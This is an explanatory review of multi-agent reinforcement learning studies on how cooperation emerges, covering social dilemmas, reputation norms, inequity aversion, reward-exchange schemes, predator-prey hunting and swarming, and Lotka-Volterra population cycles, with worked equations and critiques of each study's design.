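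When one randomly selected agent watched each game and remembered both moves, mutual cooperation rose above 90%. In a population of 50 agents it reached about 85%, but adding a second observer per game brought it back above 90%.

On average, each agent watches one game per round and so learns two extra moves. Without observers, agents kept returning to partners they knew, choosing an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 with observers. With observation, a tit-for-tat agent copies its partner's last recorded move even if the partner made that move against someone else, so agents can retaliate against a defector that has never harmed them.

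Agents that explored more reached high cooperation sooner, but their maximum level of cooperation was lower. When agents chose at random 5% of the time instead of 1%, mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. More agents became unconditional cooperators, which left the population less able to resist defectors.

Russell and colleagues' agents reached 75% cooperation without any information about strangers, whereas Leung and colleagues found that direct experience wasn't enough for cooperation. A likely reason is that victims of defection could leave in Russell's study but had to play any agent that chose them in Leung's. Unconditional cooperators were the most popular partners in Leung's study, partly because defectors sought them out. The two studies also used different payoffs and versions of Q-learning, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

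*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) placed 900 agents on a grid and let each choose which of its four neighbours to play. Two neighbours played only if both agreed, and each agent had to make the same move against every neighbour it played. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1, defecting against a cooperator gave the defector b, and all other outcomes gave 0. The share of agents cooperating fell from 98.7% at b = 1.20 to 29.4% at b = 1.26.

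In a comparison model where agents copied successful neighbours and couldn't choose whom to play, only 54% cooperated even at b = 1.1. Agents that learned when to cooperate, but not whom to play, also did worse than agents in the full model. At b = 1.22, cooperation stayed high among agents that remembered four rounds, but only 19% of agents that saw just the current round cooperated.

Ren and Zeng say that their method doesn't rely on preset norms or external incentives, but the reward they gave their agents did part of the work. If k of an agent's four neighbours make the same move as it does, its reward is

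U = [(k + 1) × own payoff − (4 − k) × average payoff of the other move] / 5

Suppose an agent's own payoff and the population's average payoff for the other move are both 2. The agent's reward is 2 if all four neighbours match its move, but −0.4 if only one does. Agents therefore gain from behaving like their neighbours, which helps clusters of cooperators form. The calculation uses averages from the whole population, which an agent on the grid could not observe itself.

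### Who assigns a reputation

A reputation can protect an agent that never meets the same partner twice. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) paired 500 Q-learners at random for single games. A central program labelled each agent good or bad according to its last move and its partner's label. Both players saw both labels before moving.

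The program's rule for assigning labels is called a social norm. For each norm Chiva Gil tested, the table shows the label an agent gets and what the population learned.

| Norm | Cooperates with good | Defects on good | Cooperates with bad | Defects on bad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
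| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |
| All Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

All Bad serves as a control, because its labels carry no information. Of these norms, only Stern Judging and Simple Standing let an agent keep a good label when it defects against a bad partner. Under Image Score, an agent that refuses to help a defector gets a bad label, so it has a reason not to punish anyone. Unlike the agents in Geng and colleagues' reputation model, Chiva Gil's agents had to learn to refuse help to those with bad labels.

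At first, under both successful norms, agents that cooperated only with good partners competed with agents that always defected. Once enough agents were selective, the whole population quickly moved to cooperation. The shift took fewer selective agents under Stern Judging.

Populations also reached cooperation more easily when the learning algorithm included random variation in its updates, or when its learning rate depended on how often an agent had tried each action in each situation. The effect of random variation fits the mathematical models in which errors from small samples helped agents escape mutual defection. Chiva Gil argues that algorithm choices like these, along with what agents can observe, explain why earlier researchers had found reputation less effective.

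The agents received the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, but the designer supplied a judge that saw every move, made no mistakes and gave every agent the same information. Chiva Gil plans to replace this judge with gossip between agents, which could be wrong or dishonest.

### Agents that dislike inequality

Another way to change the outcome is to build a social preference into the reward. Hughes and colleagues did this in 2018 with inequity aversion, an idea from economics in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, earning more. Each agent keeps a running total of recent rewards, eᵢ, in which older rewards gradually fade. Its new reward is

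rᵢ′ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The α term penalises an agent for being behind, and the β term penalises it for being ahead. Suppose three agents have running totals of 4, 1 and 1, with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If the leader eats an apple, it gets 1 − 0.05/2 × (3 + 3) = 0.85. If one of the others eats nothing, it gets −5/2 × 3 = −7.5. If that agent hits the leader with its beam and the leader's total then falls to 2, the agent's penalty shrinks to 2.5. An agent penalised for being behind therefore has a reason to punish the leader, even though punishing brings it no apples.

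Hughes and colleagues found that a few agents that disliked being behind could get a group to cooperate, because they punished defectors soon after they defected. This worked best in games like the orchard. Dislike of being ahead worked best in games like cleaning the river, but only if enough agents had it. In groups of five, two agents regularly cleaned while the group earned a large total return. Actor-critic agents with neither preference were worse at maintaining cooperation.

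In the river game, a free-rider is normally affected by its behaviour only later, when apples stop growing, but the β penalty begins as soon as it earns more than the cleaners. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed this penalty, which suggests that its timing was important. The designer supplied both the preference and each agent's knowledge of what the others had earned.

### When equal treatment is unfair

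Inequity aversion assumes that an agent that earns more than others does so by behaving more selfishly. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested groups whose agents differ. In one version of the orchard, five agents received a reward of 0.5 for each apple and five received 1.5.

Suppose all ten agents behave the same way, and the five low-reward agents have running totals of 1 while the five high-reward agents have 3. With α = 5, each low-reward agent then loses 5 × (5 × 2)/9, or about 5.6, at every step, although an apple is worth only 0.5 to it. In the experiment, low-reward agents with inequity aversion stopped moving, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples.

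A related method, social value orientation, penalises agents when the ratio between their own and others' rewards differs from a target. Under this method, low-reward and high-reward agents landed hits equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were deliberately targeting high-reward ones, since knocking them out narrowed the reward gap and so reduced the penalty.

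The repair has three parts. The first compares each agent with its own past instead of comparing raw rewards:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest running totals the agent has had so far. Agents that behave alike now get the same score, even if apples are worth different amounts to them. The second part gives each agent its own weight, so that agents with more influence on the world can have stronger social preferences. In the third part, agents see only the scores of agents in view, which pass on their latest estimates of the other agents' scores.

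With these changes, low-reward agents moved about and harvested again, both types fought less than under ordinary inequity aversion, and the two types no longer differed in how much time they spent out of the game. Another experiment used Coins, a game in which a red and a blue agent each gain from taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent. Agents without social preferences took every coin they could reach. With the modified inequity aversion, even agents with unequal rewards learned to leave each other's coins alone.

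The fix relies more on the designer, who must choose the weight for each type of agent. The scores can also be misleading. An agent that has found only one apple all episode scores 1 at that moment, the same as an agent at its peak after finding many.

### Passing rewards between agents

Instead of building in a preference, researchers can let agents reward and penalise one another. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call their method MATE. At each step, an agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected:

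r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation) ≥ 0

Here V is the agent's estimate of its future return. If the condition holds, the agent sends each neighbour a token worth x as thanks. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and checks the same condition, replying with +x if it holds and −x if it doesn't. The first agent then adds to its own reward both the largest token it has received and the lowest reply.

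When two agents cooperate, each sends thanks and accepts the other's, so each gains 2x. When one exploits the other, the defector's thanks give its victim x, but the victim is still worse off than expected and sends back −x. The tokens are new rewards rather than transfers, so sending them doesn't reduce the sender's own reward.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that these tokens remove the temptation to defect only if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. In its example, T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, so x must be at least 1. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, x = 1 is too small, because mutual cooperation then gives each agent −10 + 2 = −8, while defecting against a cooperator gives 0 − 1 = −1.

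Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, uses differences in reward instead of fixed tokens. An agent doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward and sends back the difference, which the first agent adds to its reward and the neighbour subtracts from its own. If a defector repeatedly earns T against a victim that averages S, the difference is S − T, and the adjustment swaps their payoffs. The defector's reward becomes T + (S − T) = S, and the victim's becomes S − (S − T) = T.

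| Outcome for an agent | Original payoff | With tokens (x = 1) | With reward differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In the last column, an agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, so the game the agents learn from is no longer a social dilemma. These experiments therefore test whether agents can learn the behaviour that their new rewards favour, not whether they keep cooperating when defecting would earn them more.

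In Phan and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without tokens learned to defect. Agents with tokens cooperated if they estimated future rewards, but ended in mutual defection if they judged their situation by the latest reward alone. In an orchard with twelve agents, the harvest stayed high when agents had tokens and estimated future rewards. Under the other methods, it rose at first and then declined.

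Altmann and colleagues then changed the scale of the rewards during training. Agents using reward differences kept cooperating when rewards steadily grew or shrank and when they jumped, apart from a brief dip when rewards came close to zero. With fixed tokens, cooperation fell sharply in almost every test, though not when rewards rose steadily in the twelve-agent orchard. When rewards didn't change, the two methods performed about equally well.

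Both methods depend on agents following the rules. Phan and colleagues made one agent ignore the token system. This reduced cooperation in a four-agent version of Coins but made no difference in the twelve-agent orchard. Altmann and colleagues warn that an agent could send false differences under their method and so penalize agents that had done nothing wrong. A purely self-interested agent would also prefer to ignore any penalty it received, since the penalty takes away none of its apples.

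### Learning how a partner learns

Weis and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and varied the partners. Their agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds per episode, with R = 1, T = 2, S = −1 and P = 0. Each agent played half of its training episodes against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from its moves.

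Agents trained with varied partners, some of which played fixed strategies, learned to cooperate with each other. Without the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when the fixed strategies remained but each agent knew from the start who its partner was, so varied partners helped only when agents had to identify them during play.

The explanation depends on extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for a partner while keeping most of the benefit. Suppose one player answers cooperation with cooperation 60% of the time and always answers defection with defection. A partner that always cooperates earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 per round, more than the 0 it would get by always defecting. The extorter earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. An agent that adapts to its partner will cooperate on these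 unfavorable terms. An agent that always defects can't be extorted or benefit from cooperation.

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in three steps.

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to identify each one during an episode and switch to a good response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of the way it adapted.
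3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each gave the other a reason to cooperate, so both cooperated more as an episode went on. Changes to their weights then strengthened this behaviour from one episode to the next.

When agents train against both fixed strategies and other learners, the fixed strategies keep them adaptable, which lets other learners extort them. When two such learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. An agent that knows it is facing another learner doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so neither agent can use extortion to move the other away from defection.

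The third step was less reliable with a standard actor-critic algorithm. The agents moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later returned to defection. The researchers' own algorithm, which chooses actions by predicting how a game will continue, didn't have this problem. It also had a head start, because it first learned from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

The designer did not reward cooperation or give agents a rule for predicting how a partner would learn, but did ensure that partners were always varied. The fixed strategies never learned and stayed in training however badly they did. In a population where unsuccessful agents die or copy others, defectors could eliminate the variety that made cooperation possible.

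## Experiments with predators: group hunting, restraint and herding

An agent can pick apples without help, but prey can escape, so a predator may catch more with a partner. As with apples, though, one predator can eat what another has spared. Prey can also choose whether to form a group or flee alone. Researchers have used simulations of predators and prey to study when predators work together, when they leave enough prey to breed, and why prey form groups.

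### Learning to leave some prey alive

Ritz and colleagues trained up to three predators, each of which learned independently. The prey fled by a fixed rule, bred whenever they could, and didn't learn. By default, a predator could survive a whole episode of 3,000 steps without eating, but in some experiments it could starve.

The study's sustainability score is the number of prey caught in an episode plus the number still alive at the end. If the predators catch 12 prey and 4 remain, the score is 16. Predators that kill all the prey early score poorly because none are left to reproduce.

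The herding ratio is the share of episodes that end with one to ten prey alive. An episode fails if it ends with no prey or with the maximum of eleven, which the researchers took as a sign that the predators couldn't hunt. One survivor is enough for success, so a high ratio doesn't mean that the herds were large.

In a demonstration with two predators and at most six prey, the predators couldn't hunt at first, and all six prey survived. Then the predators became good hunters and left none alive. Finally, they learned to keep about two prey alive until the end of the episode. Early in training they nearly always moved at full speed, but later they sometimes waited and sometimes moved fast. This suggests that they were holding back and hadn't just become worse hunters.

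The 2017 orchard also recovered after collapsing, but it did so because agents removed one another from the game. These predators learned restraint without being able to do that.

Ritz and colleagues suggest that each predator learned to avoid a very small herd because it loses all future catches when the last prey dies, whichever predator made the catch. Agents harvesting an orchard also lose all future apples when the last one is picked, yet larger groups of them didn't learn to protect it. Restraint was probably easier to learn with only two predators, because each could expect to catch about half the offspring of any prey it spared. It probably also helped that backing away let the prey breed, so restraint could soon lead to more catches. The researchers never put a greedy predator among restrained ones, so we don't know whether the others would have stayed restrained.

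Hunger could keep predators from learning restraint. The researchers varied how long a predator could live before its first catch, from 200 to 2,000 steps, and started the herd with two, five or ten prey. When both prey and time were short, the predators had to eat at once and didn't learn to spare any. With few prey, they did best when they had plenty of time. Predators could also take longer to learn restraint with a larger herd, because they collected a lot of reward before prey became scarce.

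### When predators hunt together

In a walled world, a lone predator can drive prey into a corner. Ritz and colleagues removed the walls and slowed the predators to make teamwork more useful. When a predator catches prey, all predators within a surrounding area, the shared catch zone, split the reward. The cooperation ratio is the share of catches made while every predator was inside that zone.

The table shows this ratio for two predators and a herd that started with ten prey. The prey's top speed was 0.08.

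| Predators' top speed | Zone radius 4 | Zone radius 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 0.035 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Slower predators made a far larger share of their catches together. That share was also higher with a wider zone, but a wider zone is more likely to contain a partner by chance, as with Wolfpack's capture radius.

Improving the prey's eyesight had a similar effect to slowing the predators. When prey could see twice as far, predators made nearly all their catches together in nine of the twelve combinations of speed and zone size.

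The cooperation ratio can be high even when most episodes fail. When the slowest predators had only 500 steps before starving and the zone was small, the ratio was 1.00, but 96% of episodes failed. The predators had too little time to learn to hunt, and the few catches they made happened to be joint. With 1,500 steps, the ratio was 0.91 and only 6% of episodes failed.

With three predators, the ratio never rose above 0.59. It was lower than with two partly because a catch by two of the three counts as a lone catch. If each partner were nearby 75% of the time, independently of the other, the ratio would be 0.75 for two predators and 0.56 for three. Joint hunting wasn't always more productive. Three predators that shared one neural network made fewer joint catches than three with separate networks, but caught about as many prey.

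### Chasers and blockers

Predators can be close together at a catch without having played different roles. Tsutsui and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, looked for hunts in which one predator chases the prey while another blocks its escape. One, two or three predators hunted a single prey in a square arena for up to 30 seconds of simulated time. The predators and prey each learned independently through a form of Q-learning. The researchers varied the predators' acceleration and whether a catch rewarded all the predators or only the one that made it.

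A lone predator almost always caught the prey if it could accelerate at least as fast. At 80% of the prey's acceleration, a lone predator rarely succeeded, and each extra predator raised the success rate. Some increase would be expected even without teamwork, because more hunters have more chances. If a lone predator succeeds 20% of the time (an invented figure), two that don't affect each other should succeed 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. Slow predators succeeded more often than such a calculation predicts in every condition except pairs that didn't share the reward.

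To identify roles, the researchers compared maps of where each agent spent its time. When only the catcher earned a reward, both predators' maps resembled the prey's (correlations of 0.83 and 0.78) because both were chasing it. When both earned a reward, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01. One predator still chased, but the other stayed in particular places where it could block the prey. In two examples with the same starting positions, predators that shared the reward caught the prey in 3 seconds, while those that didn't share it failed to catch the prey in 30.

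Three predators succeeded about equally often whether or not they shared the reward, although sharing makes blocking worthwhile for a predator that rarely makes the catch itself. Even when each predator earned a reward only for its own catches, they sometimes used the arena's edges and one another's chases to cut off the prey. A hunt can therefore look coordinated even when every predator is trying to make the catch itself.

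The predators had no built-in ability to reason about what a partner was thinking. Tsutsui and colleagues produced similar hunts with hand-written rules based largely on distances between agents. The learned policies also worked when people controlled the prey with a joystick, although the predators had never trained against humans.

These experiments test coordination more than whether predators resist the temptation to free-ride. Ritz and colleagues cite field research showing that lions often hold back when prey is easy to catch, then join the meal, saving energy while others do the hunting. Neither simulation penalized predators for effort, so they would not have saved any energy by holding back.

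### Flocking under threat

Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, tested whether prey would flock without any reward for doing so. Each prey received −1 while a predator was touching it, and the predator received +1. All agents also received a small penalty for moving and turning. Three predators and ten prey learned at the same time, with one neural network for each species. Prey stayed in the game after a predator caught them.

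The researchers measured flocking by sparsity and alignment. Sparsity is the average distance from each prey animal to its nearest neighbour, as a share of the largest possible distance. Alignment is 1 if neighbours face the same way, 0 if they face opposite ways, and about 0.64 on average if they face random directions. Over 2,000 episodes, alignment rose from 0.65 to 0.82 and sparsity fell from 22% to 19%. Ten prey scattered at random in this world would have a sparsity of about 22% or 23%, so both measures started near chance. The prey moved only slightly closer together, so alignment is the stronger evidence of flocking.

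Li and colleagues removed the predators after training to test whether prey faced the same way only because they were fleeing the same predator. The prey still aligned. Prey that had trained without predators never flocked. Flocking was weaker, with an alignment of about 0.75, when agents could see only a third as far.

The predators sometimes slowed down and gave up when their target joined a flock, although no rule required this. They also charged into flocks to scatter them and then chased the stragglers.

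Flocks can also form for reasons other than predators. In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025), agents flocked without predators as they learned to avoid both crowding and separation. In *Foraging Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Ritz and colleagues, 2020), self-interested agents following a moving target formed swarms because they could use one another's movements to find the target when most of them couldn't see it.

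The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that predators can cause flocking, but not whether flocking benefits the prey. All the prey shared one network, so their policy always changed together and no single agent could try leaving the flock while the others stayed.

### Diluted risk and predator confusion

Two common explanations of how a group protects its members are dilution of risk and predator confusion. Dilution means that a predator can take only one animal at a time, so each member of a group of n has a 1/n chance of being the victim. According to the confusion explanation, a predator facing many targets is less likely to catch any of them.

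Dilution and confusion have different effects on the group as a whole. Suppose a predator attacks a group of five and always kills one animal. With dilution alone, each member has a 20% risk of dying per attack, and the group loses one animal. If confusion also cuts the predator's chance of success to 1/n in a group of n, each member's risk falls to 1/5 × 1/5 = 4%, and the group loses an average of 0.2 animals per attack. If predators attack the group five times as often as they would a lone animal, dilution gives no protection, but confusion still reduces each member's risk to a fifth of a lone animal's.

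In *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, Olson, Knoester and Adami (2016) built this second rule into a simulation. An attack succeeded with probability 1/n, where n was the number of prey within 30 units of the target, including the target. The agents inherited controllers with small mutations and didn't learn from reward during their lives. Prey that survived longer left more offspring. Predators, which moved three times as fast as prey, evolved at the same time.

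After 1,200 generations, the average number of prey within 30 units of one another was 26.2 when higher density made attacks less likely to succeed, and 3.9 when density had no effect. Without the effect, the prey remained dispersed even after 10,000 generations. The researchers count 15 or more as a cohesive swarm and 5 or fewer as no grouping. They built the protection into the simulation, but the swarming behaviour had to evolve. Even with this protection, swarms evolved only when predators were faster than prey.

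Groups can also evolve without reducing the number of deaths. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that animals form a "selfish herd" because each tries to put others between itself and the predator. If a predator appears at a random place and takes the nearest animal, each animal's risk depends on the size of what Hamilton called its domain of danger, the area closer to it than to any other animal. An animal at the edge of a herd has a large domain, and moving inwards lowers its own risk but leaves others more exposed.

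Olson and colleagues tested this with artificial attacks that always succeeded and came every fourth step. About three quarters of the 250 prey died in each generation however they behaved, so grouping could change only which ones died. The prey still evolved swarms, in fewer than 1,000 generations when attacks came from outside the group but more than 5,000 when they came from random places. The researchers then added attacks that killed every animal in the densest part of the swarm, as a whale does when feeding on krill. When these attacks were frequent, swarms didn't evolve.

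In *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ivanov and Palamas (2022) tested predator confusion with prey that learned from reward. The predator chased whichever prey had most recently entered its view, so a fleeing animal could escape by running towards others. More prey in view gave the predator more possible distractions, but in most tests it didn't catch fewer of them. Ivanov and Palamas conclude that being in a group lengthens an individual's life without reducing the predator's overall success.

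If a new animal replaces each one the predator catches, the average lifespan is the number of prey divided by the catch rate. If the catch rate stays the same, group members can live longer only if loners die sooner. The predator most often caught animals that had broken away from the group, so its confusion seems to have shifted the danger from group members to loners without reducing the total.

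The study is less useful for finding out what information makes prey group together. Ivanov and Palamas compared prey that always knew where the predator was with prey that had to see it. They report in their results that the prey that had to see the predator formed groups, but parts of their conclusions attribute grouping to the prey that always knew its location.

### A swarm that no animal gains by leaving

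In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) gave each prey animal 1 point for every step it survived and −1,000 if the predator caught it. The predator followed a fixed rule, picking a random target among nearby prey and chasing it for a while before choosing again. One prey animal learned at a time, and after each episode the others received a copy of its policy.

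The prey learned to swarm, but in later tests, prey lived longer when they followed a simple hand-written rule to turn away from the predator and ignore the others. The researchers suspected that the swarm was a Nash equilibrium, in which no individual could live longer by leaving while the rest stayed.

Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms* by mixing the two policies in a population of ten prey. The table shows the average survival time in steps.

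| Number fleeing separately (the rest swarm) | Survival when swarming | Survival when fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 517 | – |
| 1 | 561 | 415 |
| 2 | 590 | 476 |
| 3 | 611 | 530 |
| 4 | 612 | 576 |
| 5 | 619 | 620 |
| 6 | 614 | 642 |
| 7 | 610 | 619 |
| 8 | 598 | 575 |
| 9 | 582 | 412 |
| 10 | – | 183 |

If all ten animals swarm, one that leaves survives for 415 steps instead of 517, so the full swarm is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium has seven animals fleeing and three swarming. A fleeing animal that joined the swarm would then survive for 614 steps instead of 619, and a swarming animal that left would survive for 575 instead of 610. All ten live longer in this second equilibrium than in the full swarm, but they can't reach it by leaving one at a time, because until five have left, each animal that left would live longer by going back.

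The exact position of the second equilibrium is uncertain because some differences near it are only a few steps. The training method could not have found this equilibrium because all the prey ended up with the same policy.

Whether prey would survive longer by all fleeing separately depends on the conditions. In this test they would do much worse, surviving for only 183 steps. But when Hahn and colleagues made the area four times as large, a population that fled separately clearly outlived a full swarm. Ritz and colleagues also found that a learning predator had more difficulty catching prey that fled separately than prey that swarmed. Their predator had no rule that made it switch targets, which may be why swarming protected the prey less.

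The table also helps to distinguish cooperation from selfish grouping. When the first animal leaves the full swarm, its survival time falls by 102 steps, while the survival time of the other nine rises by 44. Staying therefore helps the animal and harms the rest. Hahn and colleagues leave open whether swarming counts as defection, but it appears to here, since the animal that leaves is the one making a sacrifice.

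An agent that blocks the prey's escape in a shared hunt also increases its partner's reward. An experiment can test for this by moving one agent out of a group and measuring the effect on both that agent and the others.

### Evolving fear and a liking for company

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya let selection shape what agents find rewarding. Agents inherit their reward weights but no skills.

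At each step, the sight of a predator adds 0.1 × weight × closeness to the animal's reward, where closeness runs from 0 (none in range) to 1 (touching). With a weight of −20 and a predator at a closeness of 0.5, an animal would lose 1 point per step. A negative weight works as fear and lets an animal learn to avoid predators without first being killed. A positive weight for the sight of other prey works as a liking for company.

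Kanagawa and Doya ran five simulations of about 10 million steps, or nearly 500 generations of prey. In most of them, prey evolved a liking for other prey. Prey often evolved a fear of predators too, but in two runs most prey evolved positive weights for predators, together with a strong liking for other prey. The researchers suggest that grouping had made fear less necessary.

In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One mostly liked company and lived in larger groups. The other feared predators, spent more time alone and turned away more sharply when a predator was close. The two coexisted for millions of steps, but the second became more numerous between 8 and 9 million steps. Prey with opposite responses to predators also coexisted in the other runs. The more common type varied between runs, so the results don't show that escaping alone is generally better.

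When predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily, prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company. When food was scarce, more prey evolved a dislike of company, probably because foraging alone mattered more than the protection of a group.

In a world with harmful pits instead of predators, agents evolved an attraction to the pits rather than a fear of them in all five runs that the researchers analysed. Food built up around the pits, and well-fed agents could survive a fall, which took away 10 units of energy.

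A liking for company rewards an animal for being near its neighbours whether or not they survive, so it differs from concern for others. Kanagawa and Doya compared the two lineages' group sizes and reactions to predators, but did not examine whether grouping reduced how many prey the predators caught in total.

Predators' rewards evolved too. When predators had large mouths, their reward weight for eating often became negative, which the researchers think may have helped them avoid eating too many prey. In another run with the same mouth size, predators evolved a strong positive weight for eating. The prey population crashed, and the predators died out.

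## Simulated ecosystems in which learning populations grow and shrink

The predators in Ritz and colleagues' experiments could starve but not breed. When both species can breed and die, the size of each population depends on the size of the other. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until they eat prey faster than the prey can breed. Many predators then starve, and the prey recover. Ecologists have described this cycle with a pair of equations since the 1920s. Researchers who simulate large populations of learning agents have used the same equations to judge whether those populations behave like natural ones.

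### The Lotka-Volterra equations

If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the Lotka-Volterra equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

- αx is the number of prey born per step. The equations assume that prey always have enough food, so without predators they would multiply without limit.
- βxy is the number of prey eaten per step. Predators have to meet prey to eat them, and doubling the number of either animal doubles the number of meetings.
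- δxy and γy are the numbers of predators that are born and that die per step.

Prey numbers hold steady when there are α/β predators, and predator numbers hold steady when there are γ/δ prey. The equilibrium number of predators therefore depends on how fast the prey breed, while the equilibrium number of prey depends on how well predators turn food into offspring and how fast they die.

In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues fitted these equations to a simulation in which predators learned to hunt. When prey bred at a rate of 0.006 per step, the fitted values were α = 0.0067, β = 3.75 × 10⁻⁷, δ = 6.11 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 0.001. These values give an equilibrium of about 1,640 prey and 17,900 predators.

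The simulation started away from this equilibrium, with 5,000 prey and 10,000 predators. From that starting point, the fitted equations give the following cycle.

1. Both species grow at first, the prey by about 15 per step and the predators by about 21.
2. When predators pass 17,900, prey numbers peak at about 7,100 and start to fall.
3. Predators keep increasing until the prey have fallen to 1,640. They peak at about 34,800.
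4. Both species then decline. Prey reach their lowest number, about 100, when predators have fallen back to 17,900.
5. Prey recover while predators fall to about 7,600. Once there are more than 1,640 prey again, predators also start to recover.

A small cycle around the equilibrium takes 2π/√(αγ), or about 2,400 steps, and predators peak about 600 steps after the prey. Larger cycles like the one above take longer.

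In the equations, a population can shrink to a fraction of one animal and still recover. A simulated population of 100 can die out by chance, so large cycles are dangerous even if the equations predict that they will repeat forever.

Yang and colleagues also fitted the equations to a world where prey bred faster.

| Prey birth rate in the simulation | Prey at equilibrium | Predators at equilibrium | Steps in a small cycle |
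|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 1,640 | 17,900 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 1,270 | 24,100 | 2,000 |

When prey breed faster, predators multiply until they eat the extra prey, so raising α alone would increase the equilibrium number of predators and leave the equilibrium number of prey unchanged. The equilibrium number of prey fell here mainly because the fitted value of δ rose by about half, meaning that predators gained more from each meeting with prey.

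### Learning to hunt in a population of thousands

When Yang and colleagues published their study in 2017, most experiments with multiple learning agents used fewer than ten. Theirs took place on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. Predators started with a health of 1 and lost 0.01 per step, so a predator that caught nothing starved after 100 steps.

Predators could hunt alone or use special actions to join and leave groups. To catch a prey animal, a group needed a minimum number of members within a set distance of it. If several groups qualified, the largest won and its members shared the prey equally. A group of three would therefore beat a pair, but each member would get only a third of the food.

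The predator and prey populations rose and fell in cycles resembling those of the fitted equations. Yang and colleagues describe the lag between the species as 90°, or a quarter of a cycle, which matches the equations they fitted. But they also say that the peak of one curve lines up with the low point of the other, which would be a lag of half a cycle.

The researchers then added a second prey species that a predator could catch alone, and the three populations still followed a regular cycle. *The Ecosystem Path to General AI* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a food chain, where grass increased first, then the deer that ate it, then the wolves that ate the deer.

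The fitted values don't reliably describe individual predators. At the fitted death rate of 0.001 per step, about 90% of predators would survive 100 steps without food, though a predator with no reserves should have starved by then. Stored food and new births may explain some of this gap. The results show that the populations followed the pattern in the equations, but are weaker evidence that the same causes produced it.

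### Groups that form when the prey require it

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether predators would hunt differently when their food changed. They made the predators immortal to keep their number fixed, and supplied two kinds of prey. Only groups could catch "sheep", while a single predator could catch a "rabbit". Whenever one kind ran low, the researchers added the other. They ran the test with 10,000 predators and then with 2 million, on a map of 10,000 by 10,000 squares.

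In both populations, the share of predators in groups fell almost to zero when rabbits arrived. It rose a little as the rabbits ran out, and rose sharply when sheep arrived.

Yang and colleagues describe the predators that left their groups as selfish rather than altruistic. But a predator that joined a group to catch sheep also served its own interests, because it couldn't catch one alone. The choice to join or leave therefore resembles the Stag Hunt more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiment shows that a very large population can coordinate when each member benefits, but it doesn't test whether agents cooperate when they could gain more by defecting.

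It is also unclear how much the predators were learning as the prey changed. They may have learned one rule early, such as joining a group when sheep are in view, and kept using it. Switching off learning after a few changes of prey would test this.

### Whether learning created the cycles

Yang and colleagues conclude that the regular cycles depended on learning. For their main evidence, they trained predators in the world where prey bred at a rate of 0.006 per step, then moved them to the world where the rate was 0.01. Predators that kept learning adjusted, and the cycles continued. When the researchers switched off learning, the prey multiplied until they filled the empty squares, leaving the predators too little room to gather in groups, and the predators died out.

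This test shows that the predators had to keep learning when the prey began to breed faster, but not whether predators need to keep learning in a world they already know. The researchers could have tested that by switching off learning in the original world and checking whether the cycles continued.

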